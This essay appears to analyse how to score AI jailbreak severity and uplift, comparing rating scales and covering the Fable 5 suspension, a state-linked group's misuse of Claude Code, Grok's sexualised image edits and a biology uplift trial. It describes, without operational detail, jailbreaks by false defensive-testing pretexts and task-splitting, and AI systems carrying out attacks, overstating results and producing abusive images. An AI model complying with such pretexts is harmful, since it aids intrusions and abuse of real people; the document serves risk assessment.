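The effort needed to find a jailbreak shows how strong a model's safeguards are. To estimate risk, a developer also has to know how many people would use the jailbreak, how much more it would let them do than their existing tools, what else they must do to cause harm, and how often someone stops them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of a model's capabilities miss much of this.

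### From an answer to a harm

Take 1,000 people a year who attempt a certain kind of computer break-in. With the tools they have, 2% succeed, which makes 20 break-ins. Someone then finds a jailbreak that works every time, and 100 of the 1,000 use it. The model's help would raise their chance of success to 5%, but the provider notices 40 of them and closes their accounts, so they go back to their old tools. The jailbreak adds:

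100 × (1 − 0.4) × (0.05 − 0.02) = 1.8 break-ins a year

The attack success rate is 100%, but the number of break-ins rises by only 9%. The uplift is the difference between 5% and 2%, and it would be zero if a free open-weight model already gave attackers a 5% chance. But an easy jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If 100 such people were caught at the same rate, they would add 60 × 0.05 = 3 break-ins.

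Each break-in also has several steps, such as finding a vulnerability, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network unnoticed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing cyber tests for lacking systematic reasoning about these steps. Moderate help with every step can be more dangerous than perfect help with one. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps completes all five 3% of the time. Making one step certain only doubles this to 6%, but raising the chance at every step to 80% increases it to 33%.

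The same help is more useful to some attackers than to others. A beginner's guide to hacking, for example, offers nothing to experienced hackers. In its guidance on threat modelling, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and to consider attackers ranging from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced teams that often work for governments.

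Uplift can also mean lower costs. GAO cites an academic study that found generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. A criminal with a fixed budget could then send at least 20 times as many messages, even if none was better than a person could write.

Defenders use the same models, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders as well. If defenders in the worked example used the model to fix vulnerabilities and cut attackers' ordinary success rate from 2% to 1.8%, they would prevent about as many break-ins as the jailbreak adds.

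### Two scales for severity

A developer who receives a jailbreak report rarely has all these numbers, and reports will keep coming. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Developers therefore need a quick way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10.

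0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* offers a similar score for jailbreaks:

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)

V is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models it affects, S is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is the average quality of its output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95. The formula leaves out uplift, so a jailbreak gets the same score whether its output is a new discovery or a paragraph from a textbook.

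Two newer scales put uplift first. Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both cover only cyber jailbreaks. The table compares Anthropic's draft with the Forum's version, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

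| What assessors score | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0: no improvement on existing models and tools. 3: attacks like those of a model running without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Rises with the number of different tasks | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
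| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Rises as the user needs less effort and less skill with language models | 0: a knowledgeable person has to steer it. 3: a novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full score: already public | 0: needs a lot of money, special access or infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

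On Anthropic's scale, assessors rate a jailbreak CJS-0, "Informational", if its capability gain is zero. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total determines the level, up to CJS-4, "Critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and one that produces a standard tutorial example of SQL injection rates CJS-0.

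Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor. If every point tripled the risk, a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as risky. Adding alone would give a useless jailbreak points for being easy to find, and the rule about zero corrects this.

Assessors may raise the level afterwards but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix and an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

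The Forum's scale also adds the scores, and capability gain has the most influence on the result. It groups the first two axes as severity and the last two as likelihood. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks, will take comments until 21 December 2026, and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. Tom's Hardware finds the two scales strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

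The Forum and Anthropic define the top score for capability gain differently. Under the Forum's description, a jailbreak that unlocks everything a model can do seems to earn the top score of 3. But the attacker gains little if the unprotected model is only slightly better at hacking than public tools. Anthropic avoids this problem by tying its top score to what helps experts.

### Who sets the baseline

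Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs, and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw either then or today. In December 2021, no other tool could find it, so the jailbreak would be severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behavior would add no capability and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

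The Forum's baseline changes in the same way. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with zero gain can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

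The result depends on which existing tools assessors include in the baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this choice an open question, and open-weight models make it pressing. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models on 1,849 prompts requesting cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. If the open model's answers are good enough and assessors include it in the baseline, a jailbreak that gets the same answers from a closed model adds no risk by this measure.

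AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4–7 months in cyber capabilities. This suggests that a jailbreak rated severe when a closed model launches might rate zero within a year, even if nobody fixes it, because open models could offer the same capabilities by then.

But a score can fall to zero for two reasons. The Log4Shell score falls because defenders also have the scanners and can fix the flaw, which reduces the danger. A score can also fall because an open model has caught up, which gives attackers another tool and increases the danger. The scales measure how much one jailbreak adds, so a developer could correctly score every jailbreak of its model as zero while attacks became more common.

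Low scores can also add up. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, 25 jailbreaks at CJS-1 are as serious as one at CJS-3, but a team that handles the highest-scoring jailbreaks first might leave all 25 for later. Attackers can also combine jailbreaks, using one to get a model to find vulnerabilities, another to get code that exploits them and a third to get help hiding the intrusion. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level when jailbreaks link together, but assessors have to know about all of them, and an attacker can use a different company's model for each step. Risk can also rise gradually, as OpenAI's researchers warned it could with open-weight releases, because each new jailbreak may be only slightly better than a baseline that keeps improving.

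The developer of the jailbroken model also has a reason to choose a generous baseline. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the system that scores flaws in their own products, and favors having an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its author helped found OWASP's AI scoring project, so he isn't neutral either, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

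His other criticism is that the rating leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. Kumari reports that Microsoft takes a similar view and would judge an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the technique alone. CVSS base scores also leave out what the affected system controls, and according to Resilient Cyber the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses them to decide how quickly federal agencies must fix flaws.

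*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from CNAS, a US think tank on security policy, would capture part of this. One of its four axes, "depth", covers whether a jailbreak works for one message, a conversation or a long agent task. The others are how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people can obtain it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

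Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

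The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic mentions only Amazon's researchers.

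Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day, complaining that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry if it became the general standard.

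On 30 June, Anthropic added that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On Anthropic's draft scale, the jailbreak therefore provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0.

This is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little help, but it comes from the company whose product was off the market, and Anthropic was drafting the scale while the dispute was still recent. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they don't show what the same technique might have found in harder code, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. The exploit code, which the statement of 12 June did not mention, was also the kind of output that Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block, so the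 safeguards had failed, even if the failure was minor.

Anthropic claimed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, however, the model's documentation reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked on only some kinds of cyber request.

Access came back in stages:

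| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The directive arrives, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19 days from the start of the controls to 30 June. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

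Before the return, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to warn them promptly of significant jailbreaks. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither his remark nor the agreement established how severe the jailbreak had been.

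CNAS proposes a standing process for future cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to its severity, from a simple fix to cutting off public access. Testing other models would give the government its own baseline for comparison. In June, it either had no such baseline or did not publish one.

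### Misuse outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told the model it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions per campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets before Anthropic closed the accounts.

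The attackers relied mostly on ordinary security tools, so the model gave them speed and labour. Anthropic's scale gives a high score for greatly accelerating experts, which a scale based only on whether the model produced anything new would not count. The model was also unreliable, sometimes claiming to have working passwords that failed or secret information that was already public. This account comes from Anthropic itself, and outside researchers complained that it lacked technical details they could check.

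The case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, involved far more victims and required much less skill. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, asking Grok to show the person in a bikini or other revealing clothing, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which around 23,000 appeared to show children. The total includes pictures that did not show real people.

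Many of these users needed only a plain request, not a jailbreak. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. A jailbreak scale doesn't apply when the model complies with a plain request, so a developer that looked only at jailbreak reports could have missed the problem.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

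Nobody can ethically measure how many more people would make a biological weapon with a model's help. The closest substitute is a controlled trial with safe tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

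Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was largest for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 6% of the time.

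Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, or about today's models, which are considerably more capable. It also shows why written tests can overstate uplift, since a beginner may be unable to carry out a procedure even when a model answers questions about it well.

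### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* to show how a developer might make one. In their example, a red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to calculate from this estimate how far the extra effort discourages misuse. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate so that it can respond if the safeguards become easier to beat.

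A simple version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. A developer decides that its model may add at most five successful attacks a year. It expects 1,000 people to try to misuse the model, and anyone who gets past the safeguards gains 3 percentage points in their chance of success. The red team needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak, and half of the remaining attackers give up for every 10 hours of effort:

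1,000 × 0.5³ × 0.03 = 3.75 added attacks a year

The model is within the limit until someone publishes a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to use. About 99% of attackers then persist, and the rate rises to nearly 30 attacks a year. The developer can stay under its limit only if such jailbreaks remain usable for no more than about two and a half weeks in the year. The argument should therefore cover how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks as well as how strong the safeguards are, which is a good reason to monitor forums and pay people to report jailbreaks.

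The result is only as reliable as the inputs. If attackers without the model succeed 2% of the time, applying the range from the biology trial gives an uplift between −0.5 and +3.2 percentage points. The same calculation then gives anything from slightly fewer attacks to about four more. The trial measured typical laboratory tasks, so this example only illustrates how wide the range is. The number of attackers and how soon they give up are even harder to measure, because few attackers reveal themselves.

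One calculation can't cover every kind of attacker. Thirty hours of work may discourage most novices, but it is less than a week's work for one member of a state hacking team. The developer would need a separate estimate for such teams, assuming fewer attackers, greater persistence and probably more harm from each success.

A safety case can also leave out a danger that the developer never thought to model, such as the plain requests that worked on Grok.
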